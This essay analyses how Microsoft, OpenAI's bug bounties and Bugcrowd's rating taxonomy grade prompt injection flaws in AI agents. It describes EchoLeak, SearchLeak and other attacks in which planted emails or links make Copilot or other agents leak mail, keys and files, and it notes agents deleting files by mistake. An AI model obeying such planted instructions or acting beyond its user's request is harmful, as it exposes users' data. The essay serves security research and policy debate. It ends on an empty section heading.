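EchoLeak was a flaw in the workplace version of Copilot. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and the company finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own material, followed the instructions and leaked sensitive information.

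Microsoft scored EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction, according to the GCVE record. Under the AI table, that implies a grade of Critical, which EchoLeak received.

The "zero-click" attack still required the victim to use Copilot. A question on an unrelated subject might not have brought up the email, so the researchers wrote one long email that seemed to cover many workplace topics. Microsoft evidently does not count ordinary use of the assistant as interaction, which seems right because the attacker doesn't have to persuade anybody to use it.

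Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes three successive versions of the attack, of which only the last was fully zero-click. In the first, Copilot showed the victim a link, and the data left when the victim clicked it. The second needed no click to send the data, but it worked only if the victim had already accepted an invitation to a website the attacker controlled. The third needed neither the click nor the accepted invitation.

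Under the AI table, the first version would be Important, the second probably Important too, and the third Critical. Yet Copilot made the same mistake in all three, and the attacker could reach the same data. The researchers had only found better ways to get the data out. If they had stopped after the first version, the same weakness would have received a lower grade.

This is partly justified, because the third version is more dangerous: some recipients would have ignored the link. But the grade measures the attack the researcher built, and an attacker with more time might build a better one. A reviewer who sees a one-click leak should ask how hard it would be to remove the click, and "ease of exploitation" seems broad enough to allow for that.

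### SearchLeak, one click and still Critical

A year later, another flaw in the workplace version broke the pattern. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed one click, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link opened Copilot's company search with the attacker's instructions already filled in, and Copilot carried them out as if the victim had typed them. It could then leak emails, including security codes sent by other services, as well as meeting details and internal files.

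Microsoft agreed that SearchLeak needs a click, marking user interaction as "required" in its June 4, 2026 advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. The advisory rates SearchLeak Critical, although Microsoft's AI table rates one-click data theft Important.

Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5 (Medium), while the NVD gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). User interaction may explain the gap. EchoLeak got 3.9 points for being an easy remote attack, which would fall to about 2.8 if the victim had to take part. With the same 3.6 points for lost confidentiality, the total is 7.5 without interaction and 6.5 with it, after rounding up. Microsoft's inputs would therefore produce the NVD's score if no click were required, though other inputs can also produce it.

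STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) records another leak in the workplace version that Microsoft, as with SearchLeak, rated Critical even though it required user interaction. Microsoft gave the expected grade of Important to a third leak that required interaction, recorded in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026).

| Flaw | User interaction | Attack complexity | Microsoft's CVSS score | Grade the AI table predicts | Microsoft's grade |
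|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | None | Low | 9.3 | Critical | Critical |
| CVE-2026-26133 | Required | Low | 7.1 | Important | Important |
| SearchLeak | Required | Low | 6.5 | Important | Critical |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Required | High | 5.3 | Important | Critical |

Among the three flaws that required interaction, the one with the highest CVSS score got the lowest severity from Microsoft.

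Ease of exploitation alone might explain SearchLeak's rating, because people are used to clicking on Microsoft links at work and filters that block suspicious addresses were unlikely to stop this one. It cannot explain the rating of CVE-2026-24299, which was Critical even though Microsoft scored that vulnerability as the hardest of the four to exploit.

A better explanation may be that Microsoft used two tables. In the online-services table, a flaw's grade depends mainly on the sensitivity of the data it exposes. Customer data is classed as highly confidential, and command injection that exposes highly confidential data is Critical. The wording of the notices fits this explanation. Microsoft described EchoLeak and CVE-2026-26133 as "AI command injection", but for SearchLeak and CVE-2026-24299 it used the catalog's standard phrase for conventional command injection. Applying the AI table to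 the first pair and the online-services table to the second gives the same four grades that Microsoft assigned.

SearchLeak fits this explanation because it combined a prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. But the explanation is a conjecture based on four cases. The SearchLeak advisory does not name the table behind its grade, and the examples in the online-services table sometimes consider user interaction too. For one common web flaw, the Critical example specifies that the victim does nothing.

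Two exceptions out of three also cannot show how often Microsoft departs from the AI table. In *Toward greater transparency* (2024), Microsoft committed to issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers have nothing to install, but it made no such promise for less severe flaws. Microsoft could have graded many one-click Copilot flaws Important, in line with the table, without listing them in the public catalog.

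### What a click measures

Microsoft gives its fullest explanation of why clicks matter in its severity table for Windows. It considers them in order to separate attacks that spread quickly from those slowed by the need for a person to take part. Following a link in an email is a "normal, simple" action, not extensive interaction, so a Windows flaw that lets an attacker run code after such a click can still be Critical. Typing in a web address or clicking through a decision dialog does count as extensive and can lower the grade to Important.

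On this view, a click is evidence of how far and how fast an attack will spread, not of whether the victim agreed to the result. Someone who clicked a SearchLeak link agreed to open a Microsoft page but never had the chance to refuse a search of their mailbox.

Approval prompts are harder to judge because they do offer that chance. Suppose an employee asks an agent to deal with a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's email contains planted instructions. The agent asks permission to share a folder called "Finance" with the supplier. The employee assumes the folder holds the invoice paperwork and approves, but it also contains everyone's salaries.

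The employee clicked once, so the AI table grades this Important, the same as if the employee had followed a link and seen no question. Counting clicks can't settle whether the grade should be lower or higher. It should arguably be lower because an attentive employee could have said no. But the attack is arguably as serious as a zero-click one, because the request came from the employee's own agent during a task the employee had set.

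The researcher might even get nothing, because Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes flaws that require "extensive or unlikely user actions" and does not define the phrase. If reviewers borrowed the Windows definition, a single approval dialog would count as extensive, and the attack on the finance folder could fall outside the program. The Windows table also takes into account only whether "a prompt of some form exists", not how good the warning is or how likely people are to click through it. That may be tolerable for a warning Microsoft's engineers wrote in advance, but an agent may write its request after reading the attacker's email, so the attacker could influence the wording.

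Approval matters even more because Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent as a defense where it cannot sufficiently detect or limit an attack. Its example is Copilot in Outlook, which can draft an email but leaves the user to approve the text and send it. That click is good evidence of consent because the user can read exactly what will be sent. The employee with the finance folder saw only a name. Approving an inaccurate description of an action does not amount to approving the action, so the sharing was still effectively unauthorized.

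Ravia uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which an outsider's instructions make a model draw on trusted data "without the user's explicit consent". The violation occurs when the model uses that data, whatever the user clicks afterward. By that test, the one-click and zero-click versions of EchoLeak were equally unauthorized.

Consent, however, is difficult to apply as a grading rule. A reviewer would have to work out what a hypothetical user understood, and two reviewers could easily disagree. Clicks are easier to grade because anyone who reproduces an attack can count them. The count is a reasonable but crude measure of how many people an attack will catch. It becomes misleading when a company treats the click as proof that the user accepted the outcome. Several disputes between researchers and other AI companies center on that inference.

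Microsoft could keep counting clicks and also ask whether the screen showed the user what was about to happen, which is almost as easy to check. The screen did show this for the Outlook draft, but not for SearchLeak or the finance folder, even though the victim clicked in both cases.

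## OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty and its reproducibility rule

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty on March 25, 2026, to run alongside the Security Bug Bounty it started in 2023. A researcher who reports that an attacker can hijack one of OpenAI's agents must show that the hijack works at least half the time. Microsoft instead counts clicks as a rough guide to how many people an attack will affect.

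### Why OpenAI opened a second program

The 2023 program excluded problems with the model's behavior. Bugcrowd, which hosts both programs, said then that these were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model (TechTarget).

This worked for chatbots, whose bad behavior usually amounted to a bad answer. But when an agent obeys a stranger's email and sends out its user's files, the model's behavior causes data theft. In its policy on CVE numbers, OpenAI (2025) counted anything that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data as a technical security vulnerability. The theft fits this definition, but the policy excluded safety problems involving a model's "behavior or content",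 which covers the agent's obedience to the email.

The boundary was not strict even before the Safety program existed. In 2025, OpenAI accepted Radware's report on Deep Research and fixed the problem. The new program explicitly covers such reports, accepting issues that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" even if they are not security vulnerabilities. Staff from both programs triage submissions and can move them between programs "depending on scope and ownership", where ownership presumably means which team would have to fix the problem.

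Two reports of the same harm can belong in different OpenAI programs, depending on the cause. An agent might send a company's payroll file to a stranger because faulty code lets the stranger open it without permission. OpenAI sends flaws of that kind to the Security program. If the code works as designed but the model acts on an email asking for the file, the report belongs in the Safety program, where the maximum reward is much lower.

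OpenAI generally does not reserve CVE numbers for flaws on its own servers, so a hijack of ChatGPT's agent would probably not get one even if OpenAI treated it as a security flaw. Microsoft, by contrast, gave EchoLeak a CVE number and a public severity score, although that flaw was on Microsoft's servers. Outsiders will rarely have public scores for comparing the severity of OpenAI's flaws.

### Three kinds of agent failure

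The Safety program has three categories for agents, and only one of them requires an attacker.

| What the agent does | Attacker required | What the report must show |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a harmful action or leaks the user's sensitive data because of an attacker's text | Yes | The hijack works at least 50% of the time |
| Performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website | No | It happens "at scale" |
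| Performs some other potentially harmful action | No | "Plausible and material harm" |

The hijacking category groups actions and leaks together, as Microsoft's table does. Its term "attacker text" is broad enough to include the plain email from "Dan" that got Varonis' test agent to hand over passwords. That breadth is useful because the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false stories, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), published two weeks before the program opened.

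The website category protects OpenAI. If a user tells an agent to register thousands of ChatGPT accounts, the user has authorized the action but OpenAI has not. An agent might also do this through a misunderstanding. Either case could qualify, but OpenAI gives no number for "at scale".

The remaining category is the broadest. It could cover a coding agent that deletes its user's files because it misread the task, whereas Google's definition of a rogue action requires an attack. "Plausible" suggests that the researcher does not have to show actual harm, and "material" presumably excludes trivial mistakes.

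OpenAI applies its 50% reproducibility rule only to hijacks. An email that makes an agent delete files 5% of the time is therefore not a valid finding, but an agent that deletes files unprompted in 5% of its tasks could be. This is odd because somebody is trying to cause the damage in the email case.

The program covers the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and other products that act or read data as the user, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. It also covers connections made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside services such as email and databases. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* gives actions carried out under someone else's account as an example of the harm OpenAI has in mind. Researchers who test MCP connections must also obey the outside service's terms. This rule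 protects the service but may stop researchers from testing an attack where it would do the most damage.

### What the two programs pay

| Program | Date | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security | April 2023 | $200 to $20,000 |
| Security | March 2026 | Up to $100,000 |
| Safety | March 2026 | Up to $7,500 |
| Security | November 2026 | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products; up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses |

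To earn $7,500, a researcher must report a high-severity, consistently reproducible issue and include clear recommended steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. A hijack that works 55% of the time would meet the 50% reproducibility rule, but a reviewer might not consider it "consistently" reproducible.

Recommending a mitigation can also be hard. OpenAI doubts that anyone will fully solve prompt injection, so an outside researcher can hardly propose a way to make the model immune to it. The researcher can suggest a safeguard around the model, such as a confirmation step before the agent sends a file outside the company. This favors attacks that depend on a specific missing safeguard over those that expose a general weakness in the model's judgment.

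The maximum award is a poor guide to the typical one. In the Safety program's first few days, OpenAI paid for two reports, at an average of $500, according to Quinn. The Security program's average over the preceding three months was $590.95. Two awards are far too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that the programs differ less in their typical awards than in their maximum awards.

That difference grew in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added bonuses for high-quality reports, a five-tier loyalty scheme and short campaigns for newly launched features. The opening of OpenAI's release, carried by Targeted News Service, identifies the Security program as the one whose rewards would rise.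 Pogorelec reported no change to the $7,500 Safety maximum. A critical flaw in ChatGPT can now earn up to four times that amount before bonuses, so researchers have more reason to argue that a hijack is a security flaw.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the Safety program, as Google does from its own, but it pays for some of them elsewhere. In July 2026, it doubled the reward in a private program to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). That is nearly seven times the maximum for hijacking another person's agent. A hijack is at least as much a "discrete bug" as a universal jailbreak, so difficulty of repair cannot fully explain why hijacks earn less.

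### Ten runs at a 50% threshold

OpenAI set a success rate in its announcement but not the number of runs over which to measure it. The number of runs matters because the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next.

Suppose a reviewer tries each attack ten times and accepts it if it works at least five times. An attack that works 40% of the time in the long run should fail this test, but it has about a 37% chance of passing. Five successes can be arranged among ten runs in 252 ways, so the chance of exactly five is 252 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵, or about 20%. The chance of six or more adds about 17%.

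The opposite error is less common. An attack with a true success rate of 60% gets fewer than five successes about 17% of the time, so its finder may be paid nothing. More runs reduce both errors, as the table shows.

| True success rate | Chance of 5 or more successes in 10 runs | Chance of 50 or more successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
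| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

If an attack works exactly 50% of the time, a reviewer would accept it about five times in eight with ten runs, and close to half the time even with 100 runs. According to LLMBase, OpenAI has published an example of such an attack, an email posing as a message about a corporate restructuring that tried to make an agent collect employee data and submit it to an outside address. It worked 50% of the time when users asked for deep research on their emails.

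These figures are valid only if the researcher and reviewer count every run. If an attack works 40% of the time and a researcher tries three batches of ten, there is about a 75% chance that at least one batch reaches five successes. Submitting only the best batch would be misleading, but it is easy to do by accident because people naturally adjust an attack's wording and start counting again. A reviewer can guard against this by fixing the number of runs beforehand and ignoring the researcher's tally.

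It is harder to decide what counts as a run. Suppose a planted email hijacks the agent 80% of the times the agent reads it, but only half of users' ordinary requests lead the agent to that email. The attack then succeeds in 80% of readings but 40% of requests, so whether it meets the reproducibility rule depends on which rate the reviewer measures. In EchoLeak, too, Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email before it could follow the instructions in it.

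The success rate also depends on whose agent the reviewer tests. An attack that needs an unusual connector might work every time against the 1% of users who have installed it and never against anyone else. A researcher who tests with that connector installed can report a rate of 100%. An attack that works 1% of the time against every user would fail the rule, although both attacks could affect the same number of users.

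### Why the rate is not the harm

The expected number of hijacks is the attack's success rate multiplied by the number of agents that encounter it. An attack with a 1% success rate that reaches 100,000 agents produces about 1,000 hijacks, while one with a 60% success rate that reaches 100 agents produces about 60. Only the second attack meets OpenAI's threshold, although the first produces roughly 17 times as many hijacks.

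An attacker can often choose how many emails to send, and each additional one costs almost nothing, so a low success rate is tolerable. The attacker can also try the same person repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, seven emails have a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷). At 1% per email, it takes 69 emails to reach an even chance.

Attempts are not fully independent. A filter that stops the first email will probably stop the next six, and the recipient may notice them. A campaign against 100,000 agents also gives OpenAI many failed attempts to detect, so OpenAI might block the attack before it hijacks 1,000 of them. These are reasons to lower the estimate, but an attack that works 1% of the time can still do harm.

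Others have treated much lower rates as serious. Anthropic reported a 1.4% attack success rate for its Opus 4.5 model with improved browser safeguards and cautioned that even 1% "still represents meaningful risk". When Anthropic reduced the rate for an earlier browser extension from 23.6% to 11.2%, Willison (2025) called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate".

Those percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic averaged over many different attacks, while OpenAI's rule concerns one attack tried repeatedly. An average of 11.2% could mean that every attack works about one time in nine, or that about one attack in nine works every time and the rest never do. In the second case, the successful attacks would easily pass OpenAI's test.

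Harm also depends on what the hijacked agent does. When OpenAI described its defenses for Atlas, it acknowledged that a hijacked browser agent might forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files. An attack that empties a bank account one time in twenty is worse for its targets than one that reliably forwards a newsletter. OpenAI considers severity when it sets the reward, but the 50% rule can exclude the bank attack before that point.

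### The case for a threshold

Attacks that rarely succeed take a long time to check. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, a reviewer needs five runs if it succeeds 50% of the time and 299 if it succeeds 1% of the time. At ten minutes per run, five runs take 50 minutes and 299 take about 50 hours. Even then, the longer test may end without a success, leaving it unclear whether the attack works.

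Bounty programs already have trouble with the volume of reports. GitHub split its program into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated submissions (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). An automated researcher could try thousands of emails and submit every one that worked once, so a reproducibility threshold makes the researcher do more of the testing.

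Automation can also reduce the reviewer's work. Pogorelec describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, where engineers use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If OpenAI can run an agent 299 times overnight unattended, the work of triage is a weaker reason to set the threshold so high.

A stronger argument for the rule is that fixes are easier to test when an attack works reliably. Suppose an engineer adds a safeguard against an attack that works 60% of the time, and the next ten attempts all fail. Without an effective safeguard, that would happen in only about one of every 9,500 sets of ten attempts, so the engineer can be confident that the safeguard helped. If the attack works only 1% of the time, ten attempts in a row would fail 90% of the time even without a safeguard, and the engineer would need hundreds of attempts to tell whether it had any effect.

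The threshold also lets OpenAI stop paying for repeat reports of an attack once retraining has pushed its success rate below 50%. This avoids repeated payments for a weakness that nobody can remove completely, but an attack that no longer qualifies would still affect thousands of people if enough agents encountered it.

Agents make mistakes even when no one is attacking them, so a single leak in 100 runs may have nothing to do with the planted email. A high success rate makes coincidence unlikely, but a comparison is better evidence. The researcher could run the same task 100 times with the attacker's text and 100 times without it. If the agent leaked data ten times with the text and never without it, that would be convincing evidence of an attack, even though the attack works only 10% of the time. Ten leaks distributed at random across the 200 runs would all fall in the group with the attacker's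 text less than once in a thousand tries.

OpenAI could accept this kind of evidence for severe attacks and keep the 50% rule for the rest. The need for an exception will grow as agents become harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5 resisted every browser attack across 129 test scenarios. An email that worked against such a strong agent 5% of the time would be an important discovery, but OpenAI's rule would require its finder to make it ten times more reliable before reporting it.

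## Bugcrowd's shared taxonomy for rating AI vulnerabilities

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each wrote grading rules for their own products, but a company that opens a bounty on Bugcrowd can start from a ready-made list, the Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy (VRT), which pairs each type of flaw with a default priority. P1 means critical, P2 high, P3 medium, P4 low and P5 informational. Some entries are labeled "varies" instead, because their severity depends too much on circumstances for a default to be useful.

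The list has up to three levels. A broad category, such as server-side injection, contains specific flaws, such as SQL injection, and a flaw can have variants with different priorities. Researchers choose an entry when they submit a report, and that entry's default priority is the starting point for the rating.

### Who sets the defaults

Bugcrowd released the taxonomy in early 2016 and made it open source in April 2017. Several Bugcrowd employees, known as the VRT Council, meet every week to discuss edge cases and outside suggestions, according to the project's description, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *bugcrowd/vulnerability-rating-taxonomy*. They adopt changes by consensus. Anyone can make a suggestion on GitHub, and staff try to respond within five business days under the contribution rules in Bugcrowd's *vulnerability rating taxonomy*.

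In one such suggestion, posted in Bugcrowd's *Issues* in February 2024, a user argued that a flaw allowing a stranger to edit non-sensitive information deserved a P4. At the time, a single P5 entry covered reading, editing and deleting such information. A year later, version 1.15 narrowed that entry to viewing, so editing no longer had the lowest priority by default. It is unclear whether the suggestion prompted this change, and Bugcrowd did not add the P4 entry the user wanted.

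Bugcrowd bases its default ratings on companies' past decisions as well as on harm. Its engineers began with accepted industry guidance, then considered how often companies on the platform had accepted each type of flaw, what priority they had usually given it and how often they had excluded it from their programs. If most companies dismiss a type of report, Bugcrowd has a reason to rate it lower, even if the companies are wrong.

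The default rating is a recommendation. Bugcrowd lists the application's complexity, restrictions in a program's rules and unusual impact as reasons for a different rating. Customers can also change the priorities to suit their business and risk tolerance. OpenAI, for instance, runs its bounties on Bugcrowd but has its own 50% rule for hijacked agents.

Since May 2026, customers have also been able to write scope rules based on individual entries, a feature that Bugcrowd's *Engagement VRT Scope Rules* explains. The choice of entries can therefore affect which reports a company invites, as well as how it rates them. When Bugcrowd revises the taxonomy, it typically maps each modified entry to its replacement.

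### The first AI entries

Bugcrowd added its first ratings for language models in version 1.12 of the taxonomy, on December 18, 2023. It based them partly on the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a list of common risks from the security nonprofit OWASP. Bugcrowd credited Ads Dawson, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, with inspiring the update. Companies had received few reports about language models by then, so Bugcrowd can't have had much data on which reports companies accepted.

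| Entry in version 1.12 | What it covered | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Manipulating a prompt so that the model behaves maliciously | P1 |
| Output handling | Other software accepting a model's output without checking it | P1 |
| Training data poisoning | Getting harmful material into what a model learns from | P1 |
| Excessive agency or permission manipulation | A model having more functions, permissions or autonomy than intended, which an attacker can exploit | P2 |

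The same version added an entry for prompts that crash an application or make it unusable for others, with the label "varies".

Bugcrowd's P1 rating for prompt injection was broad. Its examples were all jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play a character that ignores its rules. Two months earlier, Google had placed jailbreaks in a user's own session out of scope, but Bugcrowd gave the same behavior the highest priority by default.

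### A technique above the power to do damage

The 2023 list put prompt injection one step above excessive agency. But injection is a way to steer a model, and the damage an attacker can do with it depends on what the model has access to. An accounting agent that can make payments might empty an account even if it follows only one injected instruction in 20, while a museum's chatbot with no tools might follow every one and produce nothing worse than a rude answer.

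In its description of excessive agency, Bugcrowd warned of "particularly dangerous consequences such as privilege escalation", which means gaining more access than one should have. Bugcrowd's *Vulnerability Priority* lists a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator as an example of a P1, or critical, vulnerability. The worst cases of excessive agency therefore met Bugcrowd's general definition of critical, although the entry for excessive agency started at P2.

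The original order is defensible. A working injection proves that an attacker can get in, while excess permission can go unused for years. For older web flaws, the technique also predicts the result fairly well. A successful SQL injection often reaches the database behind a website, which usually contains something valuable, so a reviewer who assumes the worst will often be right.

That assumption is much weaker for language models, because the same injected sentence can reach a model with no tools or one that controls a company's servers. Excessive agency can also cause harm without an attacker. An agent with an unnecessary permission to delete files may delete them by mistake, which is a reason to treat the permission itself as a serious problem.

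The entry for excessive agency would have missed many hijacks because it covered only models with more power than "intended". In Radware's attack on Deep Research, the agent used permissions it was meant to have, but on the attacker's behalf. That attack fit prompt injection better on the 2023 list, so its rating would have started at P1.

A researcher who had hijacked an agent with too many permissions could have filed the report under either entry. Injection had the higher default rating, so researchers had a reason to describe the injection and play down the permissions that made it dangerous. But the company might have most needed to fix the permissions, since it can remove an agent's right to make payments more reliably than it can teach the agent to ignore instructions from strangers.

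### From four entries to nineteen

| Version | Date | Change to the AI entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12 | December 2023 | First four language-model entries, and one for prompts that disable an application |
| 1.14 | July 2024 | Eight entries for bias, all "varies" |
| 1.15 and 1.15.1 | February and March 2025 | None |
| 1.16 | June 2025 | Probably the rebuilding of the main AI list |
| 1.17 | August 2025 | Rebuilt list in place |
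| 1.18 | March 2026 | None announced |
| 1.19.1 | July 2026 | None announced |

The bias entries in version 1.14 were meant to reduce the risk of AI "perpetuating social harm", according to Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.14)*. They cover problems such as unrepresentative data and have little to do with agents.

The larger change came between March and August 2025, when a list of 19 entries replaced the four original ratings. Version 1.16 is the most likely source of the change. *v1.16 changes* (abhinav-nain, 2025) added support for that version to one of Bugcrowd's software libraries on June 23, and Bugcrowd's announcement of version 1.17 concerned cloud and server security.

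The newer ratings appear in docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*, a third-party software package that includes a copy of the taxonomy.

| Default | AI entries in version 1.17 |
|---|---|
| P1 | Reconstructing a model by querying it; running code that compromises the full system; leaking personal data between tenants (separate customers of one service); leaking keys; poisoning training data |
| P2 | Leaking the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model); running code inside an isolated container; disabling the whole application; stealing embeddings (numerical representations of data) |
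| P3 | Cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in another user's browser) through model output; weaknesses in semantic indexing |
| P4 | Wrong factual information; making a model misclassify something; Markdown or HTML injection; disabling the application for one tenant; flooding it with queries |
| P5 | Three kinds of deceptive or disruptive characters in the input |

These ratings are probably still current, because Bugcrowd's announcements for versions 1.18 and 1.19.1 don't mention the AI entries. Version 1.18 added suggested CVSS scoring, according to *Changelogs*, and *VRT Update (1.19.1)* describes changes to entries for company networks and servers.

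The 2025 ratings depend much more on outcomes. In 2023, any failure to check a model's output was a P1. Now the default is P3 if the output runs code in someone's browser and P4 if it only inserts formatting or links. Running code is a P1 if it compromises the full system and a P2 if it stays inside a container. Disabling an application for everyone is rated two levels more severe than disabling it for one tenant.

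### No entry for what an agent does

Bugcrowd removed the general P1 rating for prompt injection and kept that heading for only one variant, leaking the system prompt, which it rated P2. It also removed excessive agency from the AI category. These changes did not correct the order of the two by swapping their ratings.

The new list works reasonably well when a hijacked agent leaks something or runs code. If a stranger's email makes the agent hand over a password, the researcher can report it as a key leak (P1). The case of the test agent that gave cloud keys to "Dan" also fits that category, whether or not his plain request counts as an injection.

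Other actions are harder to place because none of the 19 entries describes an agent that deletes a customer database, pays a false invoice or unlocks a door. The researcher has to look elsewhere in the taxonomy or argue from the general definitions. Privilege escalation, which version 1.14 moved to the category for broken access control, might fit some hijacks, but its priority is "varies". An agent that misuses permissions it already has also may not have escalated its privileges.

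The general definitions are more helpful for some actions. They list "financial theft" as a P1, which would cover the false invoice, but they are less clear about an unlocked door or a deleted file. A P3 flaw affects multiple users with little or no interaction, while a P4 flaw affects single users and needs interaction or significant preparation. A zero-click attack that hits one person at a time fits neither description neatly. If the attacker could repeat it against anyone, P3 fits best, although Microsoft would call the same attack Critical. A reviewer who read the P2 description broadly could choose that rating instead, because it includes any flaw that affects the security of the software and the processes it supports.

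Oddly, an agent that reveals its system prompt has a default of P2, even if the prompt contains only instructions to be polite, while an agent that deletes its user's files has no default. In the automotive category of the same version, making a car accelerate or brake unintentionally through its braking system is only a P3. There may be a good reason for that, such as the attacker first needing access to the car, but priorities mean little when compared across different parts of the list.

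Bugcrowd does have entries for harmful actions involving money, but it ties them to a particular technology. It rates an unauthorized transfer of funds as P1 if the flaw is in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold and move money. That entry doesn't cover an attacker who persuades an AI agent to make the same transfer through a contract that works correctly, although the victim loses the same amount.

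### Rating by type or by outcome

Besides lacking a few entries, the 2023 list set default ratings by type of flaw, regardless of what the agent did. If one injected instruction made an agent add a smiley to a meeting title and another made an agent delete a company's customer database, both flaws would have a default of P1 because both are prompt injections. A reviewer could lower the first rating, but only by considering what happened as well as the type of flaw.

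Because the taxonomy rates vulnerabilities by type, it can also rate two flaws differently even if they expose the same record. In version 1.15, reading another person's sensitive record by changing a guessable number in a web request was a P3. In version 1.17, leaking personal data between an AI product's tenants is a P1.

Elsewhere in the taxonomy, Bugcrowd allows for different outcomes. In version 1.11, it added a general entry for leaks of personal data and labeled its priority "varies", but the AI entry for leaks between tenants has a fixed priority.

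Other programs start from the outcome. Microsoft does this for prompt injection, though it has only three broad rows to choose from. GitLab, which uses the rival platform HackerOne, calculates a separate score for each report.

CVSS, the most familiar scoring system, can distinguish between changing the meeting's title and deleting the database. If both attacks are as easy to carry out as EchoLeak, each gets 3.9 points for that ease under version 3.1 of the standard. Changing the title causes a low loss of integrity, which adds 1.4 points for a total of 5.3 (Medium). Deleting the database causes a high loss of both integrity and availability, which adds 5.2 points for a total of 9.1 (Critical).

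CVSS is still fairly coarse, with only three levels for each kind of loss (none, low and high), so deleting one vital database and deleting every database a company owns could score the same. Different people can also give the same flaw different CVSS scores, as happened with EchoLeak, whereas two people who file a flaw under the same Bugcrowd entry always start with the same priority.

Bugcrowd has linked its entries to CVSS since 2017, and version 1.18 can suggest a CVSS vector, the set of judgments behind a score, to customers who opt in. This saves work, but the rating still depends on the type of vulnerability rather than the outcome. If the suggestion comes only from the entry, the smiley and database cases would get the same vector when they share an entry, and a reviewer would still have to change the judgments about damage by hand.

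### What a default is good for

A bounty platform has good reasons to accept some of these errors. Bugcrowd has used the taxonomy to handle hundreds of thousands of submissions, and a default rating lets a reviewer sort a report before anyone has worked out its full consequences. Those consequences can be hard to establish for agents because they depend on which tools each customer has connected.

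With a public list of default ratings, researchers also know what to expect and have something to compare a low rating with. Bugcrowd argued in 2023 that shared definitions would help researchers decide which flaws to look for and help companies set scope and rewards. Its chief strategy officer, Casey Ellis, told ITPro that the long-term aim was more transparent reporting of AI flaws (*Inside Bugcrowd's plans to “demystify” AI security with new vulnerability reporting scheme*).

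The list is perhaps most useful when a company and a researcher disagree about a rating. If the company wants to rate a leaked key P4, the researcher can point to the P1 default and ask what makes this case different. The company may have a good answer, such as that the key had already expired. They can then discuss the expired key, which is much easier to settle than how serious AI flaws are in general.

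"Varies" provides none of this help. It avoids giving a trivial action and a disastrous one the same rating, but the researcher and the company have to decide the rating without a starting point. They have the same problem when an agent action has no entry.

Bugcrowd already has a better model in its entries for insecure direct object references, which are web flaws that let a user reach someone else's record by changing an identifier. Since version 1.11, Bugcrowd has divided these flaws by what the attacker can do, how sensitive the information is and how easily the attacker can find the record. The table shows the entries as revised in version 1.15.

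| What the attacker can do | Identifier | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Modify and view sensitive information | Guessable by counting | P1 |
| Modify sensitive information | Guessable by counting | P2 |
| View sensitive information | Guessable by counting | P3 |
| Modify or view sensitive information | Long and complex | P4 |
| View non-sensitive information | Any | P5 |

Here Bugcrowd ranks changing information one step above viewing it, much as Google offers more for rogue actions than for leaks in its flagship products. Bugcrowd also accepts reports of unlikely attacks, but gives them a lower priority. If an attacker would have to guess a long, complex identifier, which is very hard to do, the priority falls to P4. OpenAI's 50% rule, by contrast, excludes unreliable hijacks.

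Bugcrowd could divide prompt injection in the same way. The priorities would need to change, because copying them would make the theft of an entire inbox a P3, well below its rating at Microsoft. The number of variants is a bigger obstacle. Three kinds of result (reading data, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one), two levels of sensitivity and two levels of reliability would produce 12 variants, while the whole AI category has 19 entries. Adding Microsoft's distinction between zero-click and other attacks would double that to 24.

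A shorter version could keep only the kind of result and leave the rest to the reviewer. Three variants would be enough to distinguish between reading, changing and destroying a file. They would also give a researcher who had hijacked an agent an entry to start from. The current list offers one only if the agent leaked something or ran code.

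## One prompt injection attack graded three ways

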